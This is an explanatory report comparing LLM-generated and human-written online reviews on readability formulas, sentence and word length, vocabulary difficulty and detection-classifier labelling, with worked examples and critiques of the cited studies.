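# How LLM-generated product reviews differ from human reviews in readability, word choice and predictability

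## What is compared: sources of human and machine-written reviews

Online reviews are customers' accounts of a product, meal, hotel stay or service, and shoppers use them to decide what to buy. Since about 2022, almost anyone has been able to generate reviews with a large language model (LLM), a program trained on very large amounts of text that continues or answers what a user types. Researchers have compared these reviews with customers' reviews on the years of schooling a reader would need, sentence length, variety of vocabulary, and how predictable the wording is to another language model. Their results disagree, partly because researchers differ in what they count as a human review and what they count as a machine-written one.

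An LLM handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary based on the text so far. A selection procedure picks one, the program adds it to the text, and the process repeats. A setting called temperature controls the selection. Near zero, the program almost always picks the most likely token, and at higher values it picks unlikely ones more often. The model has no experience of the hotel, so any details about the room in a generated review come from the prompt (the text that the user supplies) or from patterns the model learned from other people's writing.

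Customers' reviews get little editing. Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* that they often contain half-formed ideas, typing errors and remarks that make sense only with missing context, such as how the parcel arrived. In their random sample of 1,000 Amazon reviews of home and kitchen goods, the average length was 30 words and half the reviews had fewer than two sentences. A tenth had fewer than four words, and another tenth had more than 60. An automatic checker flagged misspellings in more than half, though such checkers can also mistake brand names for errors. About a tenth of the reviewers put words in capitals for emphasis, and some wrote "kinda" or "lol". Few reviews told a story, as only one in eight had more than five past-tense verbs.

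Reviews of companies look similar in length. In *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026) analyzed 13.8 million reviews from 2023 and 2024 on Trustpilot, a site where customers rate businesses, and found an average of 33 words. About 72 percent gave five stars and 15 percent gave one, with few in between. Average sentence length means little in a two-sentence review, so researchers who study style tend to leave out the shortest reviews, and their human samples contain a smaller share of short reviews than shoppers see.

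### Four kinds of review

The word "fake" causes much of the confusion in this literature because it conflates who worded the review with whether the reviewer had the experience.

People wrote fake reviews long before LLMs existed. *Detection of Generated Text Reviews by Leveraging Methods from Authorship Attribution* (Moosleitner, Specht and Zangerle, 2023) describes an early research dataset by Ott and colleagues, with 400 genuine TripAdvisor reviews and 400 fake ones written by paid crowd workers. LLMs can produce fake reviews for far less money. *AiGen-FoodReview* (Gambetti and Han, 2024) puts the cost of a generated review at about two-thirds of a US cent, and cites an investigation by the British consumer group Which? that found human-written fakes on sale for $18 each.

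Honest customers also use LLMs to write reviews. Someone who ate the meal can type a few notes and post the review an LLM writes from them, so the model's wording describes a real experience. Customers can also write a full draft and ask the LLM to tidy it, and then nobody can say exactly which wording is theirs and which is the model's.

US regulators also distinguish the experience a review describes from its wording. The Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024) treats a review as fake or false if it materially misrepresents whether the reviewer exists, whether they used the product, or what their experience was. When the FTC announced the rule, it gave AI-generated fake reviews as an example of reviews by someone who does not exist. But an LLM's involvement does not by itself make a review deceptive. In December 2025,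 the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* lifted a ban on review-writing tools that the agency had imposed a year earlier on Rytr, which sells an AI writing service. The agency reasoned in part that generating an editable first draft of a review is a legitimate use.

The text alone is often not enough to tell which kind a review is. *Gen-Review* (2025) notes the same problem in academic peer review, where it is impossible to determine, without a record of how a text was written, whether an LLM wrote all of it or only improved a person's prose. "LLM-generated" is therefore a safer label than "fake" for a review worded by a model, because it leaves open whether anyone meant to deceive.

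Several of the studies below call their machine-written reviews fake, but the researchers produced most of them by giving a model a real customer's account. As text, these reviews are more like an honest diner's notes written up by an LLM than a fraudster's invention.

### Four corpora

Much of the evidence on style comes from four collections of reviews. For the earliest, described in *Combat AI With AI*, Gambetti and Han (2023) gathered 447,295 Yelp reviews of New York restaurants and sampled 12,000 by "elite" users, a status Yelp gives to prolific reviewers it has vetted. They gave GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model at the time, the restaurant's name and the full text of each sampled review, and told it to write a restaurant review based on "these notes". For each prompt, they randomly chose one of two versions of GPT-3, Curie or the larger Davinci, and a temperature between 0.3 and 0.7. A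 year later they did the same with GPT-4-Turbo, this time for reviews that came with photographs.

Schäfer, Mofreh and Steinebach built a larger and more varied collection for *Ghostwriters of the Marketplace* (2026), starting from Google reviews of businesses and services and using six LLMs. Ziv, Unger and Geva built a fourth set from TripAdvisor hotel reviews for *The Impact of LLM-Generated Reviews on Recommender Systems* (January 2026). They mainly wanted to know whether software that recommends hotels works worse when it learns from machine-written text, but they first compared the human and machine-written reviews.

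| Study | Human reviews | Machine-written reviews | What the model received | Model and temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gambetti and Han, 2023 | 12,000 by Yelp elite users | 12,000, plus about 11,000 live reviews that a classifier flagged | Restaurant name and full text of an elite review | GPT-3 Curie or Davinci, 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Gambetti and Han, 2024 | 10,143 by Yelp elite users, each with a photo | 10,001 | Restaurant name and full text of a different elite review | GPT-4-Turbo, default |
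| Schäfer and colleagues, 2026 | 90,000 Google reviews from before 2018, of 100 to 300 words | 78,724 | A summary of one or two sentences, a rating and a tone | Six LLMs; 0.3, 0.7 or 1.0 |
| Ziv and colleagues, 2026 | 56,593 TripAdvisor reviews, 2002 to 2012 | One edited version and four fully generated versions of each | For editing, the customer's draft and ratings; for generating, ratings and hotel data only | GPT-4o-mini, default |

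The models span several generations, so each result applies to the models available at the time. The GPT-3 reviews date from 2022, and the newest of the six LLMs that Schäfer and colleagues used came out in 2025.

### Stand-ins for an authentic review

Researchers cannot go back and observe the experience a review describes, so each study relies on some outward sign that the review is authentic, meaning that a person wrote it about a real experience. Each sign introduces its own bias.

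Elite status on Yelp is one such sign. Users apply for it after a record of thoughtful reviews, photographs and votes for other people's posts. Gambetti and Han rely on it because it marks verified and consistent contributors, and because Yelp's own filter lets some fakes through. But elite users are practiced writers. The human reviews in the 2023 collection average about 140 words, more than four times the length of the typical Amazon or Trustpilot review. The 2024 collection is limited further to elite users who attached a picture. Comparing machine-written reviews with theirs may shrink or even reverse a gap that would appear against ordinary customers, who write much shorter reviews.

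A review from well before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, was almost certainly written by a person. Schäfer and colleagues used only reviews from before 2018, and Ziv and colleagues used none from after 2012. An early date doesn't rule out fake reviews written by people, however, and these were common. A 2016 study by Luca and Zervas, which Gambetti and Han cite, found that Yelp filtered out about 16 percent of restaurant reviews as suspicious. Schäfer and colleagues tried to limit the problem by accepting only reviewers with at least ten reviews, which again favors frequent reviewers. When GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, writes about a hotel stay that a guest described in 2006, some of the difference between the texts may also come from the gap in time.

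Some platforms verify purchases. In the Trustpilot data of Lerman and colleagues, nearly 60 percent of reviews are linked to a confirmed transaction or experience, and the researchers treat these as more likely to be genuine. But even before the events the study examines, unverified reviews averaged about one star lower than verified reviews of the same company. Lerman and colleagues suggest that unhappy customers may prefer anonymity and that businesses may encourage satisfied customers to leave verified reviews. A human set made up of verified reviews would therefore lean positive, which matters for comparing word choice because praise and complaint use different words. Verification also confirms only that a purchase took place, so a real buyer can still paste in text from a chatbot.

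### Where the machine-written text comes from

The more detail a model is given, the less it has to supply, and a full human review leaves it very little to add. In the 2023 collection, one diner complained in two sentences that the soup was bland and wondered if this was a one-off. GPT-3's three-sentence version repeated both points. Text generated this way reuses the customer's facts and some of the customer's vocabulary, so it probably understates how much a model's unaided writing would differ from human reviews.

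The two Gambetti and Han collections also handle the source reviews differently. In the 2023 collection, the elite reviews used as prompts were also the human half of the data, so each machine review was paired with a human review of the same meal, which kept the subject matter equal. For 2024, Gambetti and Han split 21,143 elite reviews into 11,000 for prompting and 10,143 for comparison, because a detection program trained on near-copies might learn the wrong patterns. OpenAI's content filter then blocked image generation for 999 of the generated reviews, which left 10,001. Because of the split, the 2024 collection doesn't allow a direct comparison of human and machine reviews of the same meal.

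Schäfer and colleagues gave their models less source material. They had GPT-4.1 and a small Llama model summarize each Google review in one or two sentences, then asked for a review of 100 to 300 words based on that summary. A model that has to turn two sentences into a hundred words must pad the text or invent details. Summaries also tend to leave out a customer's uncertainty, as Schäfer and colleagues concede, so the models worked from statements that sounded more certain than the original.

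Their prompts also strongly shaped the style. The team combined 50 prompts with 117 tones, such as "formal" and "simple grammar". They asked for emotional language because earlier work had found that ChatGPT leaves feelings out unless asked to include them. They sent a third of the collection back to the model twice more, with instructions to sound human and to add spelling and grammar mistakes. They ran another third through software that swapped words and inserted typing errors. Finally, they deleted repetitive and typically machine-like patterns from the results. These steps make the collection a good test for detection programs, which was its purpose. It is a much weaker sample of how LLMs write by default, because any average over it mixes the models' usual style with the effects of the team's instructions.

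Ziv and colleagues come closest to separating editing from writing. In their user-centric condition, GPT-4o-mini received the guest's own draft and star ratings and was asked to make the draft coherent, suitable for posting and consistent with the rating. In the platform-centric condition, it received no draft, only the ratings for things like service and cleanliness, the hotel's name, location and class, a web link, and the dates of the stay and the review, so the model had to supply every other detail. They generated this version in neutral, encouraging, constructive and critical tones. For the style comparison, they used the edited and neutral versions, on random samples of 1,000 reviews, and repeated most of the tests on samples of 5,000 and 20,000. Since all the versions describe the same stay with the same ratings, a difference between the edited and fully generated text points to the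 missing draft as the cause. However, they tested only one model, with one prompt for each condition.

The platform-centric corpus is also the closest of the four to commercial fraud, because someone who has never stayed at the hotel would have to use a similar prompt. A careful fraudster might add instructions. Meng and colleagues gave ChatGPT o1 only product data, but told it to vary the length, use some slang, and average five mistakes for every ten reviews, figures they based on their Amazon sample. If reviews like these resemble human ones in spelling, the similarity is mainly a result of the instructions.

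Salminen and colleagues built an older collection by training GPT-2 further on Amazon reviews and then having it generate about 20,000 new ones. Moosleitner and colleagues reused this data. The extra training makes a model write more like the reviewers it learned from. A chatbot that answers a customer's request has had no comparable training, so GPT-2 results from this set are weak evidence of how chatbot reviews read.

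### Labels from a classifier

In all these cases the researchers know which texts a machine wrote because they had them generated. Nobody has that information for live reviews. In 2023 Gambetti and Han tried to identify machine-written ones with a classifier, a program that sorts texts into groups, which they trained on their elite reviews and the GPT-3 versions. They ran it on 131,266 Yelp reviews posted by non-elite users from 2021 onward and flagged every review whose estimated probability of being machine-written was above 0.5708, the cutoff that had worked best on their validation data. They flagged 8.48 percent of the reviews, or about 11,000. The style figures in the 2023 paper compare these flagged reviews with the rest and do not come from the 12,000 texts known to be written by GPT-3.

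Gambetti and Han conclude that up to 8.48 percent of the reviews were AI-generated fakes. The number cannot bear that reading. On their own test data, half human and half machine, the classifier's precision was 95.8 percent (the share of flagged texts that were machine-written) and its recall 95.2 percent (the share of machine-written texts that it flagged). Those two figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 4.2 percent of human reviews. Suppose the same rates held on Yelp, and let *p* be the true share of machine-written reviews. Then

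0.952*p* + 0.042(1 − *p*) = 0.085,

which gives a *p* of about 0.047. Nearly half of the flagged reviews would be the work of people. Had there been no machine-written reviews on Yelp at all, the classifier would still have flagged some 5,500.

The true error rate could well be higher, because the classifier was trained on human reviews only from elite users and then applied only to reviews from other users. Running it on reviews from before GPT-3 would have measured false positives directly, since every flag would be wrong, but Gambetti and Han excluded those years from the data they classified.

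Even if the classifier made few errors, the comparison would still be somewhat circular. The classifier used only the text, so it selected reviews for their style, and any style differences measured afterward may partly reflect that selection. Gambetti and Han acknowledge that they had no true labels, and they repeated the analysis at several cutoffs. As the cutoff rises to 0.99, the flagged share falls to 0.10 percent, about 130 reviews, and the perplexity result changes direction along the way. This check shows how much the results depend on the cutoff, but it cannot show whether the flagged reviews were machine-written.

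Labeling reviews by hand is unreliable, because human judges also rely on style and did barely better than chance in the experiment by Meng and colleagues. Schäfer and colleagues list one earlier dataset labeled this way, by Yang, for which a researcher collected Amazon reviews and judged 1,116 of them to be AI-generated.

Lerman and colleagues compare verified with unverified Trustpilot reviews in the seven days before and after OpenAI cut its prices or released a new model, without labelling individual reviews as human or machine-written. They assume that cheaper or better machine text will show up mainly among the unverified reviews. This method can reveal a shift in ratings across millions of reviews but cannot identify the individual reviews behind it, so evidence on reading grade or vocabulary still has to come from reviews that researchers generated themselves.

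## Reading-grade formulas and sentence length

Readability formulas estimate how hard a text is from features that a program can count. Most of the popular ones date from the 1940s to the 1970s, when their developers wanted a quick way to match schoolbooks, newspapers and military manuals to readers. Nearly all combine sentence length with word length. Long sentences make a reader keep more in mind at once, and long words tend to be rarer. The formulas don't measure meaning, so shuffling the words within each sentence of a review doesn't change its score.

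Four formulas account for most of the results below. The Automated Readability Index (ARI), from 1967, is

ARI = 4.71 × (characters ÷ words) + 0.5 × (words ÷ sentences) − 21.43

The constants turn the result into a US school grade. In an example from Gambetti and Han (2023), a ninth-grader should be able to follow a text that scores 9.2. They favored ARI because a computer counts characters more accurately than syllables. One extra character per word raises the score by 4.71 grades, while one extra word per sentence raises it by half a grade.

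The other three formulas use syllables:

Flesch Reading Ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

Flesch-Kincaid grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

Gunning Fog = 0.4 × [(words ÷ sentences) + 100 × (long words ÷ words)]

Reading Ease scores normally fall between 0 and 100, with higher scores for easier texts. Flesch-Kincaid uses the same two ratios with different constants to produce a school grade. Fog estimates years of schooling. It counts words of three or more syllables as long, with some exceptions, such as proper names, though not every program applies these exceptions.

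### One review scored by hand

Take an invented review of a kettle:

> The kettle boils fast and looks nice. The lid cracked after only two weeks. Customer service never answered my email so I returned it.

The text has three sentences, 24 words, 34 syllables and 108 letters, and one word ("customer") has three syllables. It averages 4.5 letters per word and 8 words per sentence, so its Automated Readability Index (ARI) is 4.71 × 4.5 + 0.5 × 8 − 21.43, or 3.8, which means a fourth-grader should be able to read it.

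A customer typing on a phone might leave out the period after "nice". The words would be the same, but the average sentence would have 12 words instead of 8, and ARI would rise to 5.8. Without the period after "weeks" as well, the review would be a single sentence at nearly a twelfth-grade level.

| Formula | Three sentences | Two sentences | One sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARI | 3.8 | 5.8 | 11.8 |
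| Flesch-Kincaid grade | 4.2 | 5.8 | 10.5 |
| Gunning Fog | 4.9 | 6.5 | 11.3 |
| Flesch Reading Ease | 78.9 | 74.8 | 62.6 |

Spelling matters much less, since a typo that adds or drops one letter changes the ARI of this review by 0.2. A missing space has a larger effect. Writing "nice.The" turns two words into one, and a program that looks for a space after the period will also miss the end of the sentence, which gives an ARI of 6.4. Programs also differ in what they count as characters. Counting the three periods would add 0.6 to the original score, so small differences between studies that used different software mean little.

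### Opposite results from Yelp

Gambetti and Han (2023) reported that machine-written reviews were slightly easier to read. The Yelp reviews that their classifier flagged as GPT-3 text had an average Automated Readability Index (ARI) of 6.82, compared with 7.05 for the rest. People probably wrote many of the flagged reviews.

The 0.23-grade difference is also tiny, equivalent to about half a word per sentence, and it reached statistical significance because the comparison covered 131,266 reviews. The paper's summary of results gives no standard deviation (the typical distance of a review from its group's average) for ARI, but the test statistic and group sizes imply one of about 6.4 grades. The same calculation for star ratings gives almost exactly the standard deviation that Gambetti and Han published, so the method seems sound. The difference is therefore about 4 percent of a standard deviation,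 and guessing which of two random reviews, one from each group, had the higher grade would be close to chance.

Gambetti and Han also printed three GPT-3 reviews beside the elite reviews used as prompts, so the authorship of these three is known. Scored by hand, each GPT-3 review has a higher ARI than its prompt. The score rises from 1.7 to 2.3 for a complaint about bland soup, from 4.5 to 5.2 for a mixed review of a brunch, and from 7.2 to 10.9 for a happy review of a dim sum restaurant. In the brunch and dim sum reviews, the average word length hardly changes, and the whole increase comes from longer sentences. Three examples picked as illustrations can't establish an average, but they don't support the idea that GPT-3 wrote more simply than its sources.

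A year later, Gambetti and Han found a large difference in the opposite direction with GPT-4-Turbo, using reviews they knew the model had written. The table gives their averages, with standard deviations in brackets. The last two columns are not in their paper but follow from the formulas if their software used the standard constants.

| Measure | Authentic | GPT-4-Turbo | Gap | Due to longer sentences | Due to longer words |
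|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARI | 6.84 (3.00) | 12.20 (1.90) | 5.36 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| Gunning Fog | 7.71 (2.37) | 12.29 (1.66) | 4.58 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Flesch Reading Ease | 79.93 (9.26) | 57.78 (8.15) | −22.15 | −5.0 | −17.1 |
| Words per sentence | 14.10 (5.39) | 19.05 (3.15) | 4.95 | | |

GPT-4-Turbo's sentences were 4.95 words longer on average. ARI adds half a grade for each extra word per sentence, so sentence length accounts for 2.5 of the 5.36 grades. The remaining 2.9 must come from word length. ARI adds 4.71 grades for each extra character per word, so GPT-4-Turbo's words were about 0.6 characters longer. The same reasoning applied to Reading Ease gives an extra 0.2 syllables per word. Sentence length and syllables per word also determine the Flesch-Kincaid grade, which Gambetti and Han did not report. It works out to about 5.6 for the authentic reviews and 9.9 for GPT-4-Turbo's.

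Sentence length accounts for nearly half of the gap between LLM and human reviews on ARI and Fog, but less than a quarter on Reading Ease, which gives syllables much more weight. A study that reports only Reading Ease therefore mostly measures word length.

In their 2024 paper, Gambetti and Han write that authentic reviews have more words per sentence and take longer to read, but their table gives higher figures for the machine-written reviews on both measures. The table is almost certainly correct and the text mistaken, judging by the Fog scores. Multiplying a Fog score by 2.5 gives the average number of words per sentence plus the percentage of words with three or more syllables. For the authentic reviews, this total is 19.3. If their sentences had averaged 19.05 words, only about 0.2 percent of the words could have been that long, which is implausible in reviews where "restaurant" and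 "delicious" must come up often. With the table's figure of 14.10 words per sentence, the share is a more believable 5.2 percent, compared with 11.7 percent for GPT-4-Turbo.

The human averages in the two papers are similar, at 7.05 and 6.84. The results disagree because the text labeled as machine-written scored 6.82 in one paper and 12.20 in the other. Part of that difference could come from the change of model, but part must come from the classifier's mistakes in the earlier paper.

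Earlier studies of fake reviews written by people had disagreed in the same way. Gambetti and Han cite one that found them simpler than truthful reviews and two that found the opposite. Later papers on AI text also disagree. *Improving trust in online reviews* (Santos and Antonio, 2025) cites the 2023 result as evidence that AI content is generally easier to understand. *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* (Xia, Stańczak and Roth, 2026) describes AI text as tending to be less readable, citing Markowitz, Hancock and Bailenson's study of hotel reviews, among others.

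### How much sentence length varies

GPT-4-Turbo's reviews also varied less than the authentic ones. The standard deviation of words per sentence was 3.15, against 5.39 for the authentic reviews, even though the model's average was higher. If the scores follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of the machine-written reviews averaged between 16 and 22 words per sentence, while the same share of authentic ones averaged between about 9 and 19. ARI scores also varied less, with a standard deviation of 1.90 grades against 3.00.

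Some of this is to be expected from how Gambetti and Han built the collection. One model answering one prompt produced all the generated reviews, while many customers wrote the authentic ones. The authentic reviews also varied more in length, and an average over three sentences varies more than an average over ten. A fairer test would compare the model with a single prolific reviewer, or compare many customers with a mix of models and prompts.

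These figures describe differences between reviews, but sentence length can also vary within a review. A review with a three-word sentence and a thirty-word sentence has about the same average sentence length as one with two sixteen-word sentences. Santos and Antonio found that sentence length and word length varied less in AI-generated hotel reviews than in genuine ones. They compared 800 genuine reviews of Chicago hotels from the dataset by Ott and colleagues with about as many that they generated using ChatGPT, Gemini and two commercial writing tools, which they prompted to imitate human style. They describe the differences from charts and acknowledge that they ran no significance tests, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

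In Santos and Antonio's study, the AI-generated reviews had more words for a given number of characters, so their words were shorter on average. In Gambetti and Han's 2024 collection, the AI-generated reviews had longer words. Santos and Antonio also computed six readability scores as inputs for a detection program. After screening out overlapping or unhelpful measures, they kept Flesch Reading Ease and three others and dropped Flesch-Kincaid and Fog. The screening indicates that readability scores carried some information about who wrote a review in their data, but it doesn't show whether the AI-generated reviews were harder or easier to read.

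### What happens when the prompt asks for casual writing

Meng and colleagues compared 25 real Amazon reviews with 25 written by ChatGPT o1 and found almost no difference in sentence length. The real reviews averaged 11.52 words per sentence and the ChatGPT reviews 11.45. Word length seems to have been similar too. Their table gives average word length per sentence as about 44 and 43, values that make sense only as characters per sentence. On that reading, words in both groups averaged just under four characters.

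This outcome was likely because the prompt included instructions to use slang, make deliberate mistakes, vary sentence lengths and occasionally write a very short sentence for emphasis. The result is evidence only that o1 could match ordinary customers when given such instructions.

The sample is also very small. Real reviews have about three sentences each and generated ones about four, so the averages are based on roughly 74 human sentences and 104 machine sentences. The standard deviations are about 6 words in both groups, so the margin of error for the difference between the averages is about ±3.4 words. The comparison could easily have missed a true gap of three words, which is worth 1.5 grades on ARI. A gap of nearly five words, like GPT-4-Turbo's, would be hard to reconcile with these results, so the comparison is still somewhat informative.

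Meng and colleagues tested each feature with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest difference between two distributions. With 25 reviews in each group, that difference has to reach 40 percentage points to be significant at the usual level, so "no significant difference" here means only that the groups weren't very different. For example, the generated reviews averaged 66 words and the real ones 36, but that difference was not significant either.

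It is also unclear whether people vary their sentence length within a review more than the model does. The average variance of sentence length was 36 for the real reviews and 15 for the generated ones. But the standard deviation of this variance among the real reviews was 78, so a few customers with very uneven sentences probably account for most of the difference. The generated reviews varied more in total length, presumably because the prompt asked for both brief and detailed ones.

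Xia and colleagues offer better evidence that the prompt affects sentence length, since they used far more text. They had seven LLMs write Amazon reviews and other kinds of text using six types of prompt, ranging from a bare request with the item, title and rating to one that made the model criticize and revise its own draft. They then trained detection programs on the output of one prompt and tested them on the output of the others. For reviews by Llama 70B, changes in accuracy from prompt to prompt correlated strongly (above 0.7) with changes in the number of sentences of ten words or fewer. The same model, writing about the same products, produced noticeably different numbers of short sentences depending on the prompt. Any average sentence length for "LLM reviews" therefore depends on the prompt used.

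### Results from other kinds of writing

Some recent measurements cover newer models, but in other genres. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) compares academic peer reviews by 12 LLMs with those by human referees. The human reviews had a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 13.1 and a Fog score of 14.7. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that Anthropic released in late 2025, scored 13.7 and 14.2, while the older Llama-3.3-70B scored 25.4 and 25.8. According to the paper's summary, LLMs score higher than people on both formulas, but Haiku's Fog score was slightly below the human one.

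If Llama's words averaged about two syllables, its reading grades correspond to sentences of around 45 words. At that length, its 194-word reviews would each contain only four or five sentences. Llama may have written bulleted lists without periods, which a program may count as one long sentence. If so, the grades mostly reflect the reviews' layout.

LLM text also scored as harder to read in two studies of scientific writing. *Not too long do read* (2025) tested LLMs on very short summaries of papers, which are supposed to make the content more accessible. On all seven formulas, including ARI and Fog, every LLM's summaries scored as harder than both the human-written summaries and the original abstracts. The human-written summaries were slightly easier than the abstracts. *LLM-REVal* (2025) compared whole papers and found that the LLM-written ones had shorter sentences but a higher Flesch-Kincaid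 grade, so their longer words must have outweighed the shorter sentences.

Short answers to a survey question, which are closer to reviews in length and tone, showed an even wider gap. Lebrun, Temtsin and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence*, compared ten human explanations of a decision about buying a used car with ten from ChatGPT. The human answers scored 80.1 on Reading Ease and 6.1 on ARI, close to the scores of the Yelp elite users, while the AI answers scored 39.2 and 13.5. But the AI answers had also gone through Undetectable.AI, a program that rewrites text to get it past detectors, on its "University" setting. That setting may have produced much of the gap.

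Tweets gave the opposite result. Alsadhan (2026), in *Is AI Catching Up to Human Expression?*, compared human-written posts with tweets that six models from 2024 and 2025 had written to express a given emotion. The human text was the more complex by every formula:

| Source | ARI | Gunning Fog | Flesch Reading Ease |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 9.5 | 9.8 | 72.1 |
| LLaMA 3 | 6.4 | 5.3 | 82.5 |
| Jais | 5.9 | 5.1 | 78.6 |
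| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5.3 | 4.8 | 81.3 |
| Mistral Medium | 5.0 | 3.9 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4o | 4.7 | 3.9 | 87.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.7 | 3.6 | 92.2 |

Alsadhan concludes that LLMs favor accessibility and fluency over complexity, but punctuation could explain part of the gap in scores. GPT-4o's Fog score of 3.9 means that its words per sentence and its percentage of long words add up to about 10. Its sentences therefore averaged at most about ten words, and since the machine-written tweets had a median of 17 tokens, many of GPT-4o's probably contained two sentences. For the human tweets, the same sum is 24.5. Their median length was between 14 and 21 tokens, depending on the dataset, so a sum that high suggests that a typical tweet counted as one sentence. Some people do write one long sentence, but others write two and leave out the period between them, as in the kettle review.

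The prompt matters here too. Alsadhan asked for tweets about everyday topics that conveyed an emotion through tone and word choice, and a model would be expected to answer with short, plain sentences. Together with the results for peer reviews and scientific summaries, this makes it unlikely that LLMs write at the same reading level for every task.

### Are the formulas valid for reviews?

A formula calibrated on edited prose can fail on reviews in several ways, most obviously because many reviews are too short. "Great product." has an ARI of 7.8 and "Love it." scores −6.3, a gap of fourteen grades that no reader would see. Meng and colleagues' sample showed that reviews of two or three words are not rare on Amazon, so scores like these will turn up in any large set of ordinary reviews.

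Missing periods cause even larger errors, because sentence length has no upper limit. An 80-word review with no periods and an average word length of 4.3 letters has an ARI of 39. If one unflagged Yelp review in 140 looked like this and none of the flagged ones did, that alone would produce the whole 2023 difference of 0.23 grades. Nobody has shown that this happened, but such extreme scores would help explain why the standard deviation in the 2023 data was 6.4 grades, more than twice that of the longer elite reviews in the 2024 collection. Comparing medians would have been a simple safeguard, because a few extreme values hardly affect them.

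Lists create the same problem. The customer's review of the dim sum restaurant ends with five dishes separated only by hyphens. The review has an ARI of 7.2 if the list is counted as one sentence, but 3.6 if a period is added after each dish. GPT-3 included the dishes in a grammatical sentence of 31 words, so some of the gap in ARI between the customer's version and GPT-3's depends on how a program handles the customer's list.

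Some errors raise the grade and others lower it. Ellipses and repeated exclamation marks can make a program count extra sentence breaks, which lowers the grade, although Meng and colleagues found such punctuation in only about 1 percent of sentences. Software that disguises AI text can have the same effect. One answer that Lebrun and colleagues ran through Undetectable.AI came back with "Therefore" as its own sentence, which lowers the average sentence length.

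Reading-grade formulas are volatile on short texts, so Alsadhan dropped texts of three tokens or fewer and calculated one score for each source's combined tweets. Pooling the tweets stops a two-word text from getting its own grade, but it can't restore missing periods, and it removes all information about how much individual texts vary.

The large 2024 gap holds up against these objections. The authentic reviews in that collection averaged roughly ten sentences each, so two-word oddities had little effect on their grades. If elite users left out periods, that raised the human grades and made the gap look smaller than it was. The 2.9 grades that come from word length hardly depend on punctuation. Given that prompt, GPT-4-Turbo wrote longer words, and almost certainly longer sentences, than practiced Yelp reviewers.

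Its reviews don't necessarily require a twelfth-grade education. Words such as "experience", "atmosphere" and "delicious" are long but familiar to almost everyone, while "Har Gow", the first dish on the dim sum list, counts as two very easy words. The formulas also give different results for the same text. The ten human survey answers collected by Lebrun and colleagues were suitable for 10- to 11-year-olds according to ARI, but for 13- to 14-year-olds according to most of the other formulas. Scores at the top of the scale, such as 25, don't correspond to any school grade. The scores are useful for comparing long, properly punctuated texts, but much less useful for judging who could read them.

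Reading time is a more direct measure of effort, but only if it reflects how people actually read. Both papers by Gambetti and Han calculate it by multiplying the number of characters by 14.69 milliseconds, so it measures only length. *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026) compares human texts with LLM rewrites of them, using a model trained to predict how long people spend on each word. The rewrites used longer and less common words, and their predicted time per word was higher. But they were also shorter, so the predicted time for the whole text was slightly lower. None of the four grade formulas could have shown this drop in total time, because they use only averages and ignore the length of the text.

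## Vocabulary difficulty and variety

Word length is only a rough guide to a word's familiarity, so researchers also count the words missing from a list of familiar ones or compare the number of distinct words with the total. Both measures change with the length of the text, and human and machine-written reviews often differ in length. Some published differences in vocabulary shrink or reverse when researchers account for length.

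### The Dale-Chall list

Edgar Dale and Jeanne Chall published a readability formula in 1948 and revised it in 1995. It counts a word as difficult if it is not on a list of about 3,000 familiar words. According to Readability Formulas' *Dale-Chall Word List*, fifth-graders should know 80 percent of the entries, but the list includes some unimportant words and leaves out some important ones.

The npm package *dale-chall*, a copy of the Dale-Chall word list for programmers, has 2,942 entries. They include "aboard" and "absent" but not "absolutely", "accommodating" or "accurate". A customer who calls the staff "absolutely accommodating" has therefore used two words that count as difficult, though few adults would struggle with either. The list also includes "Christmas" and "April" but not "email", which is too recent.

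The full formula, as given in Conversational Featurizer's *readability module*, the documentation of a text-analysis program, is

Dale-Chall score = 0.1579 × (percentage of difficult words) + 0.0496 × (words ÷ sentences)

with another 3.6365 added if more than 5 percent of the words are difficult. Because the formula uses a percentage, a text doesn't score higher just for being long. But Gambetti and Han, who provide the main results for reviews, reported only the number of difficult words per review.

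To count difficult words, a program splits the text into words and looks each one up in a list of familiar words. The programmer has to make several decisions that can change the result. Dale and Chall's instructions for counting by hand accept regular endings, so "aches" is as familiar as "ache", but a program that looks only for exact matches will flag "aches" as difficult. The customer's review of the dim sum restaurant uses "dumplings" four times, which could add four difficult words or one, depending on whether the program counts repeats. A simple lookup also flags names, including nearly every brand and the "Har" and "Gow" in the customer's review, which GPT-3's version left out. A customer who lists the dishes then seems to have a harder vocabulary than one who writes that everything was good.

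Gambetti and Han don't explain in either paper how the program handled repeated words or names. Their 2024 paper describes the list in one place as 3,000 words that are hard to understand, which would mean the program counted the words on the list. The results rule this out. Most words in ordinary English are on the list, so a 150-word review would have scored over 100, but the authentic reviews averaged about 20.

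### Difficult words and the length of the review

In the 2023 Yelp data, reviews that the classifier flagged as GPT-3 text averaged 6.76 difficult words, 3.94 fewer than the rest. Gambetti and Han concluded that a wider audience could understand them. However, the flagged reviews were much shorter. Dividing the published reading times by the 14.69 milliseconds allowed per character gives the average lengths. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published averages and do not appear in either paper.

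| Reviews | Difficult words | Reading time (seconds) | Characters | Difficult words per 100 characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, flagged as GPT-3 | 6.76 | 2.87 | 195 | 3.5 |
| 2023, not flagged | 10.70 | 5.21 | 355 | 3.0 |
| 2024, GPT-4-Turbo | 39.06 | 11.96 | 814 | 4.8 |
| 2024, authentic | 19.77 | 9.93 | 676 | 2.9 |

Adjusted for length, difficult words were slightly more common in the flagged reviews than in the others. The original result shows that these reviews were short, not that their vocabulary was simpler.

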